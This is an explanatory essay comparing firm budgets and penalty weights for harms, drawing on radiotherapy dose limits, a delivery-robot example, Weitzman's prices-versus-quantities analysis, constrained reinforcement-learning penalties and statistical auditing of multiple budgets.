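Some organs suit a firm limit better than others. The risk of myelopathy rises from 0.2 per cent at a spinal cord dose of 50 Gy to 6 per cent at 60 Gy and 50 per cent at 69 Gy, so there is good reason to set the limit near 50 Gy. The risk of pneumonitis rises much more gradually, from 5 per cent at a mean lung dose of 7 Gy to 10 per cent at 13 Gy, 20 per cent at 20 Gy and 40 per cent at 27 Gy. Because the risk does not jump at 20 Gy, a limit there reflects how much risk people will accept, and a patient whose lungs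 receive 19 Gy would still benefit from a lower dose.

A limit on a single measurement can also be easy to exploit. The QUANTEC table includes a rule that no more than 30 per cent of the lung should receive 20 Gy or more. A plan that gives 60 Gy to 29 per cent of the lung and 19 Gy to the rest would pass, with a mean dose of about 31 Gy. A plan that gives 21 Gy to 31 per cent of the lung and nothing to the rest would fail, although its mean dose is only 6.5 Gy. Based on these mean doses, the first plan would cause pneumonitis in more than 40 per cent of patients and the second in about 5 per cent. Marks and colleagues warn that both planners and optimisation software can easily manipulate such rules.

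Clinics respond by setting several limits for one organ. The prostate protocol in one of the studies below has seven for the rectum alone, each for a different dose level. This makes the rule harder to exploit, but it also means there can be far more budgets than harms.

Separate limits still miss some interactions. Craft cites evidence that the dose to the heart helps predict pneumonitis (lung inflammation), a link planners rarely take into account. The limits also change as evidence accumulates. QUANTEC's limits gave neither parotid gland priority, but *Dose-volume predictors of post-radiation xerostomia in head and neck cancer* (2026) supports keeping the gland on the side away from the tumour at 20 Gy or less, or below about 24 to 26 Gy if that is impossible.

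### Adjusting weights by trial and error

Many plans may meet the dose limits, and for some patients no plan does, so limits alone do not produce a plan. According to *Personalized treatment planning with a model of radiation therapy outcomes*, the usual approach is to combine all the objectives into one weighted sum, with weights that planners choose subjectively. A physician says what the plan should achieve, and a planner adjusts the weights and limits, runs the software and shows the physician the result. They repeat this until they have a satisfactory plan or run out of time. Craft calls the process inefficient and says it often leads to plans that could be better.

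The weights are hard to choose because they multiply quantities with no clinical meaning. A typical penalty adds up the squared excess dose over all the cubes in an organ, so an excess of 2 Gy in each of 1,000 cubes and an excess of 20 Gy in each of 10 cubes both give 4,000. The second is much more dangerous in the spinal cord, where damage to a small area can be enough to cause a complication, but any weight penalizes both equally.

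The weights that work in practice can look arbitrary. *Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution* (Wheeler, West and colleagues, 2024) reports one hospital's final settings, which put a weight of 29.9 on the share of the rectum receiving more than 51.8 Gy and 0.044 on the share receiving more than 39.6 Gy. The first weight is about 680 times the second, but a doctor could not tell from that ratio how much of the rectum would receive either dose.

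Craft considers multipliers of limited clinical use because they apply only to small changes and often measure improvement in an objective that means little to a doctor. Most planning systems at the time of that review did not report them.

### Meeting a ranked list in order

Ranked planning replaces most of the weights with an order of priority. Craft gives an example that starts with a limit of 45 Gy on the spinal cord, which no later step may exceed:

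1. Find the plan with the highest probability of controlling the tumour within the cord limit. Suppose this probability is 98 per cent.
2. Require a probability of at least 97 per cent from now on. Among the plans that achieve this and meet the cord limit, find the one with the lowest mean lung dose.
3. Fix the lung dose at or slightly above that level, and minimise the dose to the next organ on the list.

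The percentage point given up in the second step is called a slip factor. Without it, the software could not give up even a fraction of a per cent of tumour control, however much that would spare the lungs.

In the delivery robot example, the result depends heavily on the order of the goals and the slip allowed. Suppose the town allows at most 4 near misses, then maximizes reward, then minimizes blocked minutes. The highest reward within the limit is 8, with 6 blocked minutes. If the town allows no slip in reward, the last step changes nothing. If it lets reward slip to 7, blocked minutes fall to 5.27. Minimizing blocked minutes before maximizing reward, with no slip, would reduce blocked minutes to 2.8 but leave a reward of only 3.6.

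Clinics call such a list a wish-list. *Enhancing Radiotherapy for Locally Advanced Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Patients with iCE* describes one for lung cancer. Its firm limits include maximum doses to the spinal canal and to the nerves that serve the arm. It then ranks tumour coverage first, followed by the mean doses to the lungs, heart and oesophagus. An oncologist and an expert planner tuned the list on five patients and made final adjustments after trying it on four more. The team still needs trial and error, but does most of it once for a type of cancer and can reuse the list.

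In an earlier study by Voet and colleagues, physicians chose automatically produced ranked plans over manual ones in 97 per cent of head and neck cases. This strongly supports the method in that clinic, but it does not isolate the benefit of ranking, because the system also automated planning that people did by hand for the other plans.

### Navigating among plans with sliders

With a ranked list, the doctor sees one finished plan and cannot easily find out what a different compromise would look like. Plan navigation addresses this by calculating a set of plans beforehand. Each is Pareto optimal, meaning no objective can improve without another getting worse.

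The planner starts by choosing firm limits and a list of objectives. The software then calculates a plan that optimises each objective on its own, a balanced plan, and more plans to fill the gaps between them. When the planner moves a slider to lower the dose to one organ, the sliders for the other organs show how their doses change. The software updates them almost instantly by mixing the plans it has already calculated.

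Mixing two plans works because dose is proportional to beamlet strength. If one plan gives a parotid gland a mean dose of 20 Gy and the larynx 50 Gy, and another gives them 30 and 40 Gy, combining them at half strength gives 25 and 45 Gy. The arithmetic is the same as for the robot's routes, but the patient receives the average dose directly, so the clinic doesn't need a rota or a random choice.

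The mixed plan may be impractical to deliver because the machine would need every beam shape from all the plans in the mixture, so the software converts it to a simpler plan. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool*, report that this conversion often lowers plan quality and that further optimisation is needed to recover it. The final plan can therefore differ from the one the planner selected.

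*Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners to efficiently produce high quality treatment* (Kierkels, Visser and colleagues, 2015) compared sliders with manual planning for 20 patients with head and neck cancer. Three novices made the slider plans. Planners with at least five years' experience had made the manual plans, which the hospital had used to treat the patients. Two oncologists scored all the plans without knowing which method had produced them, then chose between the two plans for each patient.

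| Result | Manual planning | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Average planning time | About 205 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Mean dose to the parotid gland away from the tumour | 28.1 Gy | 23.0 Gy |
| Predicted risk of dry mouth from that gland's dose | 27.1% | 18.7% |
| Predicted risk of swallowing problems | 35.4% | 36.9% |
| Oncologists' score for overall quality, out of 5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Preferred by the oncologists | 60% | 40% |

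The novices worked almost five times as fast and lowered the parotid dose by 5 Gy, yet the oncologists slightly preferred the manual plans. They may have been influenced by underdosed spots in the main tumour target, for which they scored the slider plans 3.5 and the manual plans 3.9. The differences in both this score and overall quality could be due to chance. The oncologists also scored the two methods almost the same for parotid dose, which suggests that blinded reviewers can miss a difference that matters to patients.

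The slider plans did not reduce the predicted risk of swallowing problems. Kierkels and colleagues expected this, because they had not included the swallowing muscles among the objectives, and sliders show trade-offs only among the harms that are included.

The novices also chose the final plans without an oncologist. The study therefore shows that sliders help inexperienced planners work efficiently, but not how well doctors use them to express their own preferences. *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* reports that the choice of plan varies appreciably with the physician's experience, and that choosing among so many trade-offs is especially hard for beginners.

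Specialists disagree about how much freedom doctors should have here. Supporters of sliders argue that patients differ in their tumours, anatomy and medical history. Others prefer a fixed procedure because it makes treatment more consistent. Craft recommends that clinics have both options and choose between them for each type of cancer.

### Automating the choice of weights

Wheeler and colleagues combined the two approaches by using sliders to set weights for future patients. Their system has three levels of goals, and it gives fixed weights of 1,000 to the most critical goals and 250 to the goals for the tumour. For the remaining trade-offs, an operator moves sliders on one patient's plans until the result looks right, and the system stores those weights. It then adjusts them for each new patient, because the same weight can have different effects in different patients.

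In a small test, the stored preferences transferred well to other patients. The researchers chose two slider positions for one prostate patient that gave mean rectal doses 7.4 Gy apart. For nine other patients, the same two positions gave an average difference of 8.7 Gy.

They then tested the system on 40 patients at two hospitals. Its plans reduced the mean rectal dose by 3.7 Gy at one hospital and 1.8 Gy at the other, compared with the plans the hospitals had used. At each hospital, an oncologist and a planner reviewed the plans together without knowing their origin, and they judged the automated plan better for 31 of the 40 patients. The high dose fitted the shape of the target somewhat less closely in the automated plans, but this matched the preferences the hospitals had expressed during calibration. The study is good evidence that people can set weights by looking at their consequences,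 although it measured doses and opinions, not complications.

Even this method requires a lot of computation when there are many trade-offs. The system calculates a plan for every combination of settings, so four trade-offs with five values each need 625 plans. The researchers usually explored fewer than five trade-offs at a time and handled the rest in sequence.

Huang and colleagues removed the sliders and had their system give every objective equal emphasis. Four planners each reviewed the plans for 10 past prostate patients and rated the plan acceptable in 82.5 per cent of reviews. They found that the plan needed no changes in only a quarter of reviews, and their complaints about the rest included too much dose to the rectum. During a later pilot with 41 new patients, planners typically needed about 10 minutes to make a plan acceptable. Equal emphasis is still a choice of weights, but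 it gave planners a useful starting point.

Researchers are also using language models to adjust weights. Nusrat, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Local large language model‐guided optimization for prostate radiotherapy planning*, connected a model to a clinical planning system and had it tune the weights for 17 prostate patients. Every weight started at 1, and the list of objectives stayed fixed.

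*Autonomous radiotherapy planning via agentic orchestration* (2026) explains that an autonomous planning system can read both limits and preferences in a physician's instructions, such as a mean parotid dose below 26 Gy or a request to prioritize preventing dry mouth. Anyone can check the finished plan against the 26 Gy limit. The request to prioritize preventing dry mouth leaves the system to decide how much dose other organs should receive in exchange, so a physician who wants to control that tradeoff still has to inspect the plan or set more limits.

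### When the limits conflict

Tumours at the top of the throat, behind the nose, can lie so close to the brainstem, optic nerves and spinal cord that no plan treats the whole tumour and keeps every organ within its limit. Lee, Ng and colleagues asked an international panel of specialists to vote on what to do in *International Guideline on Dose Prioritization and Acceptance Criteria in Radiation Therapy Planning* (2019). The guideline gives organs a dose goal and a higher maximum for difficult cases, much like the soft and hard bounds that residents might set for the robot.

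If the maximum still conflicts with treating the tumour, more than 90 per cent of the panel would protect the critical organs first. The guideline also suggests ways to ease the conflict, such as giving chemotherapy first to shrink the tumour or making a new plan during treatment as the patient's anatomy changes. For the robot, the equivalent would be to look for another route before deciding which budget to break.

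Treating the whole tumour takes priority over an organ's dose limit when the complication is less serious than a recurrence. Marks and colleagues write that, for most patients whose cancer is curable, missing the edge of a tumour is worse than damaging healthy tissue. They cite a small study of tumours around the eye, in which 4 of 12 came back after narrowly targeted treatment and none of 12 did after treatment of the whole eye socket. Doctors may also routinely exceed lung and heart limits for some advanced lung cancers, because the patients have no good alternative. A published limit is therefore often a strong default that a doctor can override.

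One hospital in China has a formal procedure for relaxing the dose limit for the spinal cord. *Target-prioritized IMRT for nasopharyngeal carcinoma with tumor proximity to the spinal cord* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes 145 patients whose tumours lay within 2 centimetres of the cord. A senior physicist first tried to make a plan within the usual limits, and a second physicist tried to improve it. If both agreed that no plan within the limits could treat the tumour adequately, they referred the case to the physician, who explained the risks and obtained the patient's written consent before relaxing the cord limit.

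The hospital usually limited the dose to 50 Gy in the spinal cord and a 3-millimetre safety margin around it, but relaxed this limit for 106 of these patients. In the relaxed plans, the median maximum dose to this region was 56.2 Gy, and the maximum exceeded 60 Gy for 22 patients. None of the 106 developed myelopathy during a median follow-up of almost eight years.

This result is weaker evidence about the limit than it might seem. Within the cord itself, the median highest dose was only 46.1 Gy, and 29 patients exceeded 50 Gy. At the rates in the QUANTEC table, doctors would expect about two cases at most, so seeing none is not surprising. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true rate could be as high as 2.8 per cent, 14 times the rate QUANTEC gives for 50 Gy. Li and colleagues conclude that their results do not justify changing the standard limits. The study had no comparable group whose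 doctors kept to the limit and treated the tumour less fully, so it cannot show whether relaxing the limit saved lives.

### What carries over to other systems

Radiotherapy planners can calculate the dose from a plan and reject a bad plan before treating anyone, although the calculation is imperfect because organs move and patients lose weight. The robot's designers may have to put it on the street to learn how many near misses a policy causes. Sliders would then display estimates, and a position that looks safe could be unsafe.

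Doctors also have decades of records that connect doses with injuries, but Lee and colleagues found that the evidence for their limits came largely from retrospective studies. A town that sets a budget of 4 near misses per 100 deliveries has no table showing how many near misses lead to an injury. It could collect these figures and revise the budget later, as doctors did with radiotherapy limits after 1991, but its first limits would depend heavily on judgement.

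The difference in who decides may be the hardest to overcome. One physician is responsible for each treatment plan, and the patient who risks the complications also stands to benefit and can discuss the trade-off and refuse it. Pedestrians who meet the robot may never order a parcel, and nobody asks for their consent before it comes down the street. A slider could show the town how fewer near misses would lead to more blocked minutes, but the parents and wheelchair users would still disagree about where to set it.

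The procedures for handling limits are easier to transfer. A town could require two people to confirm that the robot cannot meet its budgets, and it could name who may approve an exception. The town could also measure near misses in several ways, so that the robot cannot satisfy one measure by causing fewer but much more dangerous encounters.

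## Choosing a budget or a weight for each harm when conditions may change

A town can also give some harms a budget and others a weight. The choice matters more when the parcels, streets or routes change, because the same budgets and weights can then lead to very different behaviour. As long as nothing changes, designers can convert a budget into a weight or a weight into a budget.

### The robot under changed conditions

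Suppose one town sets weights of 2 for near misses and 1.5 for blocked minutes, so its robot takes Detour. A neighbouring town sets a budget of 4 for each, so its robot mixes the three routes. Conditions then change, and both towns retrain their robots without changing their weights or budgets.

| Change | Weights 2 and 1.5: near misses, blocked minutes, reward | Budgets 4 and 4: near misses, blocked minutes, reward |
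|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 3, 2 | 4, 4, 5.25 |
| Fast earns 13 instead of 10 | 8, 2, 13 | 4, 4, 6 |
| A canal path opens, with reward 5 and 1 of each harm | 1, 1, 5 | 4, 4, 7.625 |
| A festival doubles near misses on the three old routes | 4, 8, 7 | Cannot be met |

When Fast earns 13, its weighted sum rises from −9 to −6 and overtakes Detour's −8.5. Any earnings above 10.5 would have been enough. The robot with fixed weights therefore switches to Fast, which changes the harms it causes. The robot with budgets keeps the same mixture, but its multipliers rise from 1.875 and 1.375 to 2.5 and 1.5.

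The canal path shows the drawback of fixing the amount of harm. With weights, the robot sends every parcel that way, and both harms fall from 3 to 1. With budgets, it sends only a quarter of the parcels along the canal, which leaves enough of both budgets to send the rest by Fast and Slow. The reward rises, but pedestrians gain nothing unless somebody lowers the budgets.

Which town does better depends on how the damage grows. If every near miss does 2 units of damage and every blocked minute 1.5, the weights match the damage exactly. After Fast becomes more valuable, reward minus damage is −6 with weights and −8 with budgets. But if each near miss beyond the fourth does 10 units of damage, perhaps because people start walking in the road to avoid the robot, the switch to Fast lowers the total with weights to −38, while the total with budgets stays at −8.

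A weight can also become unsuitable when the system itself changes. Ramirez and colleagues argue that weights rarely transfer from one task or design to another, and that limits transfer more naturally. They reason that a weight's effect depends on the scale of the reward and the cost. In a small example from *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), the researchers reduced the cost of entering a hole in a simulated world and had to increase the penalty weight to get similar behaviour. A budget would also need converting if its units changed, but only by simple arithmetic.

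### Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities

Governments face the same choice when they regulate pollution. They can limit emissions, which fixes a quantity, or tax them, which fixes a price. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), points out that the two are equivalent if the government knows all the costs and benefits. Any advantage of one over the other must therefore come from uncertainty.

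In his model, a firm can avoid an amount q of pollution, which costs the firm C(q) and benefits society by B(q). The government must choose a quantity or a price before it knows the firm's costs exactly, and the choice stays in force for some time. Near the best quantity, the cost of avoiding one more unit rises with slope m, and the benefit of avoiding one more unit falls with slope b. This means the damage from one more unit of pollution rises with slope b as pollution increases.

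Now suppose that avoiding each unit costs α more than the government expected. Under a quantity rule, the firm avoids the same amount as before. Under a tax, it avoids α/m less, because it stops where the cost of one more unit equals the tax. If the damage per unit were constant, this response would be worth α²/(2m) to society. But the damage per unit rises as the firm pollutes more, which takes away bα²/(2m²). With σ² as the variance of α, the average advantage of prices is

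Δ = σ²/(2m) − bσ²/(2m²) = σ²(m − b) / (2m²)

A weight (a price) is better than a budget (a quantity) if m is larger than b, and worse if m is smaller. Suppose a town typically misjudges the reward lost per near miss avoided by 2, so σ² is 4, and m is 1. If b is 0.5, a weight is better by 1 unit of reward. If b is 3, a budget is better by 4. If b is 0.5 but m is only 0.25, a budget is better by 8, because under a weight the same misjudgement now changes the number of near misses by 8 instead of 2.

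Weitzman's example of steep damage is a river close to the point where pollution makes it unfit for swimming. Climate change is the usual example of flat damage, because warming depends on gases accumulated over many years, and one year's emissions change the total only slightly. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, estimate that a price-based policy for greenhouse gases has several times the expected net benefit of a quantity-based one.

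The formula is not symmetrical. As m approaches zero, a small error in the price causes an enormous error in the quantity, but no similarly common situation makes setting quantities disastrous. Weitzman concludes that cautious planners will often prefer quantities. He adds that quantities tend to do better when costs follow straight lines with a few kinks. The delivery robot's costs have this shape, so its harms jump when the value of Fast passes 10.5 instead of shifting gradually as that value rises.

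Uncertainty about the damage does not appear in the formula, because neither a tax nor a quota responds to it. This changes if damage and avoidance costs tend to rise together. Before Christmas, for example, prompt deliveries may be worth more, and more crowded pavements may make each near miss more dangerous. A fixed weight would then allow more near misses when each is more dangerous, which favours a budget.

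Prices have an advantage when there are many independent sources of harm. Each source responds to the same price, so most of the avoidance happens where it is cheapest, and the sources' separate errors partly cancel out. With n similar sources whose costs vary independently, prices are better as long as b is less than n times m. A town with four such districts might prefer one weight to four separate budgets. A single budget for the whole town would also shift avoidance to the districts where it is cheapest, though residents of the other districts might object.

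Kaplow and Shavell object that Weitzman's case for quantities holds only if the tax rate is fixed. They argue that taxes are better than quantity limits if the government can make the tax follow the actual schedule of harm, or adjust the rate when it turns out to be wrong. Weitzman mentions a two-rate tax as a possible alternative, but he compares only single prices and quantities because they are simple and common.

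### When two pollutants interact

A regulator with two pollutants can tax both, limit both, or tax one and limit the other. Ambec and Coria (2013), in *Prices vs quantities with multiple pollutants*, show that the best choice depends on whether cutting one pollutant makes cutting the other cheaper or more expensive. Catalytic converters reduce nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds together, so these pollutants are complements. Scrubbers in power plants neutralise acids but use energy, which increases carbon dioxide emissions, so acids and carbon dioxide are substitutes.

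In the model from their 2011 working paper, avoiding amounts q₁ and q₂ costs the firm

C = mq₁²/2 + mq₂²/2 + ωq₁q₂ + θ(q₁ + q₂)

The number ω is negative for complements and positive for substitutes. The regulator knows m and ω but not θ, which raises or lowers the cost of avoiding both pollutants. The benefits are the same for each pollutant, with slope b. The table gives the best policy when m is 1.

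| Slope of marginal damage, b | Complements (ω = −0.5) | Substitutes (ω = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.43 | Tax both | Tax both |
| 0.43 to 1 | Tax one, limit the other | Tax both |
| 1 to 1.5 | Limit both | Tax both |
| Above 1.5 | Limit both | Limit both |

Even when two pollutants are identical, taxing one and limiting the other can be the best policy if they are complements. When both complements are taxed and avoidance turns out to be cheap, cutting one makes cutting the other cheaper still, so the firm cuts both by more than it should. A limit on one pollutant prevents this feedback and leaves some flexibility in the other. If b is 0.7 and θ has a variance of 1, taxing both complements is 0.8 worse than limiting both, while the mixed policy is 0.15 better than limiting both. For substitutes, the mixed policy is never the best choice.

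When both budgets bind, the robot's near misses and blocked minutes behave like substitutes, because tightening one budget can make the other harm harder to reduce. The result therefore suggests using budgets for both or weights for both. Near misses and noise might be complements if driving more slowly reduces both, so a budget for one and a weight for the other could make sense. This is only a rough guide, since the model assumes that costs are smooth, the pollutants are equally serious, and the damage from each does not depend on the other.

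Often someone else already regulates one of the harms. Stranlund and Son (2015), in *Prices versus Quantities versus Hybrids in the Presence of Co-pollutants*, derive rules for this case, including when the existing regulation is inefficient. For example, a town with a statutory noise limit would have to consider that limit when choosing the form of its near-miss rule. When several jurisdictions set their own rules and their uncertainties are independent, Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*, finds that each should still compare the slopes of its own marginal costs and benefits.

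### How far the analogy goes

A system trained on a weighted sum behaves much like a firm that pays a tax. Its designers, like the government, choose a number before they know exactly how much reward the system will lose with each reduction in harm. Weitzman's reasoning therefore applies well to a town that sets its numbers once and retrains the robot regularly.

It applies less well between training runs, because a firm adjusts when it notices that its costs have changed, but a trained policy usually stays the same until somebody retrains it. If a festival doubles the near misses, a robot trained under a budget of 4 may exceed it on the first day. The budget controls the harm under new conditions only if the system keeps measuring the harm and updating its multipliers, or if the designers stop it and retrain it. Ramirez and colleagues make the related point that a system that meets a limit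 on its training data may break it on new data, and using penalties instead does not solve the problem.

Unlike Weitzman's government, designers can often train the robot in simulation, see how much harm a weight produces, and revise the weight before deploying it. Weitzman acknowledges that the difference between prices and quantities disappears if planners can adjust continually and producers respond at once. The choice between a budget and a weight therefore matters less when a town can measure harm and retrain the robot more often.

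Taxes also raise money, which a government can spend on the people who suffer from the pollution. The robot's penalty is only a number in a calculation, so when the robot accepts a penalty of 2 and frightens a pedestrian, the pedestrian gets no compensation. This weakens the case for using weights for harms to people outside the service, even when the damage per unit is constant.

### A budget for one harm and a weight for another

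In Weitzman's example, fish come from a large lake, where costs are nearly flat, and a small pond, where costs rise more steeply than benefits fall. The best policy is a quota for the lake and a price for the pond. Designers can likewise combine quotas and prices within one system.

Suppose the town sets a near-miss budget of 4 and a weight of 1 on blocked minutes. The robot sends a third of its parcels by Fast and the rest by Slow, with 4 near misses and 6 blocked minutes. If Fast then earns 13, only the reward changes. If the canal path opens instead, the robot sends 3/7 of its parcels by Fast and 4/7 along the canal. Near misses stay at 4, but blocked minutes fall from 6 to 1.4. The budget firmly limits near misses, the harm the town fears most, while the weight still penalizes each blocked minute.

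The way a system enforces its limits can interfere with its weights. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* combines limits with weighted terms that discourage high power use and sudden movements. When the robot breaks a limit, training may end the run, which reduces the value of all later rewards and penalties. If a step earns 2 for the task and loses 5 for power use, its score is −3. A violation with a 50 per cent chance of ending the run would shrink this to −1.5, so the robot would gain by breaking the limit. To ensure that ending a run can never improve the score, the paper makes every term zero or positive. For example, it rewards low power use on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of penalising high use.

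### A steeper weight above the limit

A town can also follow Kaplow and Shavell's suggestion and raise the penalty weight as the harm increases. Suppose the weight for near misses is 1 up to an average of 4 and 3 above that, and the weight for blocked minutes is 0.5 up to an average of 4 and 2 above that. Under the original conditions, the robot causes exactly 4 of each harm. The multipliers for budgets of 4 and 4 are 1.875 and 1.375, which lie between the lower and higher weights, so each harm is worth causing at the lower weight but not at the higher one.

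This design also removes the tie between routes that prevents plain weights from selecting the right mixture. Fast alone now scores −7 and Detour alone −2.5, while the mixture of 1/4 Fast, 1/4 Slow and 1/2 Detour scores −0.75. This works only if the designers apply the penalty to the average over all deliveries. If they applied it to each route separately, the robot would have no reason to mix.

The two-step penalty behaves like a budget when Fast becomes more valuable and like a weight when a safer route opens. If Fast earns 13, the robot still causes 4 of each harm. If the canal path opens, both harms fall to 1. The robot exceeds the limit only if Fast earns more than 15.4. At 20, near misses rise to 6. Whether it should be able to exceed the limit when the reward is high enough depends on the harm.

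This flexibility requires setting more numbers. Each harm needs a threshold and two weights, so ten harms need 30 numbers. A town can derive them if it has a good idea of how damage grows, but otherwise it has to find both a budget and two weights for each harm.

### A fixed penalty above a threshold

Setting the lower weight to zero leaves a penalty that applies only above the limit. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use one to train a language model to be helpful without giving harmful answers. The model maximises

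J_R − λ max(0, J_C − d)

where J_R is the average helpfulness score, J_C is the average harm score, d is the limit and λ stays fixed. An earlier method, Safe-RLHF, used a multiplier that rose and fell during training.

They prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. If rewards run from 0 to R_max, exceeding the limit can never gain more than R_max, so it cannot be worthwhile once the penalty is larger than that. For the robot, with rewards up to 10 and a permitted excess of 0.1, this gives a weight of 100. The guarantee applies to the average harm score and to the best possible policy, which training may not find. Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by testing several values.

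In the main comparison, people judged both models' answers to 1,172 prompts, some of them written to trick the model into giving harmful answers. They judged the new model's answer less harmful in 677 cases and Safe-RLHF's in 455, with 40 ties. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 602 cases and Safe-RLHF's in 503. On 120 unseen trick prompts, the new model gave 106 safe answers and Safe-RLHF gave 22, but the harm scorer that judged these answers had also been used to train the new model.

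This is good evidence for the whole method but weak evidence for the fixed penalty, because Pandit and colleagues also replaced the harm scorer, and the better scorer could account for much of the improvement. They say the old scorer had reacted to words such as "dangerous" even in harmless answers. The experiments also had only one type of cost, so they do not show how fixed penalties work with several.

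Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, apply a penalty to individual runs instead of the average. The system keeps track of the harm it has caused so far, and once a run passes the limit, the penalty covers all the harm in that run. To keep the probability of exceeding the limit at or below p, it is enough for the weight to be at least

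(best reward with no limit − best reward if no run may exceed the limit) / (p × limit)

If these rewards are 10 and 6, the limit is 4 and p is 5 per cent, the weight must be at least 20. This method suits harms where a bad day matters more than a bad average. Such a large weight can make the system too cautious, so one version of the method lowers it by 5 per cent at a time while recent runs stay within the limit.

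### Penalties that enforce several budgets

With several harms, designers can add a penalty for each excess and multiply them all by the same factor κ:

maximise J_R − κ Σ max(0, J_Ck − d_k)

*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proves that this penalized problem has the same solutions as the original problem with budgets if κ is at least as large as the largest multiplier. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) states the same condition and uses one factor for several limits in autonomous driving. Designers therefore need only a rough upper bound on the multipliers, not an exact value for each.

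The robot example shows why κ should be strictly larger than the largest multiplier, as *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) requires in its version of the theorem for a single limit. With budgets of 4 and 4, the largest multiplier is 1.875. If κ is exactly 1.875, the correct mixture scores 5.25, but so does sending two-thirds of the parcels by Fast and one-third by Slow, which causes 6 near misses. With any larger κ, the correct mixture scores better.

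The factor κ also needs to be large enough to enforce the budgets if conditions change. A κ of 2 enforces both budgets at first, but when Fast earns 13, the near-miss multiplier rises to 2.5. The robot then switches to the mixture with 6 near misses and incurs the penalty. A κ of 3 would have enforced the budgets in both cases.

If designers square the excess in the penalty, a very small excess adds almost no penalty, so the robot always goes slightly over budget. Multiplying the squared excess by 10 leaves near misses about 0.09 over a budget of 4, and multiplying it by 100 leaves them about 0.009 over. *CSPO* (2026) explains that smooth penalties like this generally need an infinitely large factor to match the budgets exactly, and warns that large factors can make training noisier and the system too cautious.

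Zhang and colleagues find a similar drawback in their own method. Their bound on the error from using data collected under the previous policy grows in proportion to κ times the number of budgets. They therefore limit how far the policy can change in each update. They also use a common scale for the estimated effects of actions on reward and cost, so that one value of κ works reasonably well across tasks. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) uses a factor of 5 in a related method and finds it effective across different tasks, although the researchers could not calculate the largest multiplier.

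Zhang and colleagues tested two budgets in a simulated navigation task, with a limit of 25 for entering hazardous areas and 20 for hitting pillars. When they trained the system with only one of the limits, it met that limit but exceeded the other. When they trained it with both limits, it met both but earned less reward. This shows that a single factor can enforce two budgets. But the test did not include a method with adjustable multipliers, so it does not show which approach handles several budgets better.

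### Choosing a form for each harm

The table summarizes these considerations. When they conflict for the same harm, a steeper weight above a limit is often a reasonable compromise.

| Consideration | Favours a budget | Favours a weight |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from one more unit | Rises sharply near a known level | Stays about the same |
| Reward lost by avoiding one more unit | Changes little, or the system jumps between a few options | Rises steadily |
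| Times when the task is most valuable | The harm is also more serious then | The harm is no more serious then |
| Safer options that may appear later | Somebody will review and lower the limit | Nobody is likely to revise the numbers |
| Conditions in which no policy meets the limit | The service can stop | The service has to continue |
| Several places or groups | Each needs its own protection | Reductions can happen wherever they are cheapest |
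| Source of the number | A law or a public promise sets a level | People can compare harms but know no clear threshold |
| Changes to the reward or its scale | Frequent, and nobody will retune the weights | Rare, or designers can retune the weights each time |

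## Testing a trained system against several budgets

Once the designers have trained the robot, somebody has to check the result. With budgets, an auditor can check one harm at a time. For near misses, the auditor watches a sample of deliveries, counts the near misses and compares the rate with the town's limit. The auditor doesn't need to know the reward or how the designers trained the robot.

Weights don't give the auditor a threshold for passing or failing a robot. Suppose a robot with weights of 2 and 1.5 takes Fast and causes 8 near misses. The auditor could show that Detour would score higher, but that would show only that the designers missed the best policy for their weights. If Fast earned a reward of 13, it would be the best policy and would still cause 8 near misses. Setting a minimum for the weighted sum would not help either, because a robot could reach it by earning more reward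 instead of frightening fewer people.

*Article 9*, the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act's rules on risk management, requires developers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which an auditor can check. The remaining risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and overall. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that regulators first choose an acceptable failure rate, a value judgement like setting a speed limit. A system then passes only if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is within that limit. The method for calculating a 95 per cent upper bound gives a figure at or above the true failure rate in at least 95 per cent of repeated tests.

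### Testing one budget

Suppose a harm may occur in at most 5 per cent of episodes, where an episode is one complete run, such as a conversation or a day's deliveries. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to certify this limit with 90 per cent confidence, because a system with a true rate of 5 per cent would complete 45 episodes without a failure only about one time in ten. If one failure occurs, the auditor needs 77 episodes in total, and if two occur, 105. For 95 per cent confidence, the auditor needs 59 episodes without a failure.

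The closer the true rate is to the limit, the longer the test has to be. A well-trained system uses all of a binding budget, so its true rate equals the limit and it will fail at least 95 per cent of such audits however long they last. Designers therefore need to train for a stricter limit than the one the auditor will apply. With a budget of 4 near misses per 100 deliveries and a test of 10,000 deliveries, the robot passes if it causes at most 366 near misses, or 3.66 per 100. If near misses occur independently, a robot trained to average 3.4 per 100 passes about 92 per cent of the time, and one trained to average 3.9 passes about 12 per cent of the time.

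### Ten budgets and ten tests

Now suppose there are ten harms, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing a system that is just over the limit. If the system exceeds all ten budgets and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one wrong pass is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) gives the same figure for checks on a system's confidence estimates. It adds that tests on the same samples tend to be wrong at the same time, which lowers the figure only slightly.

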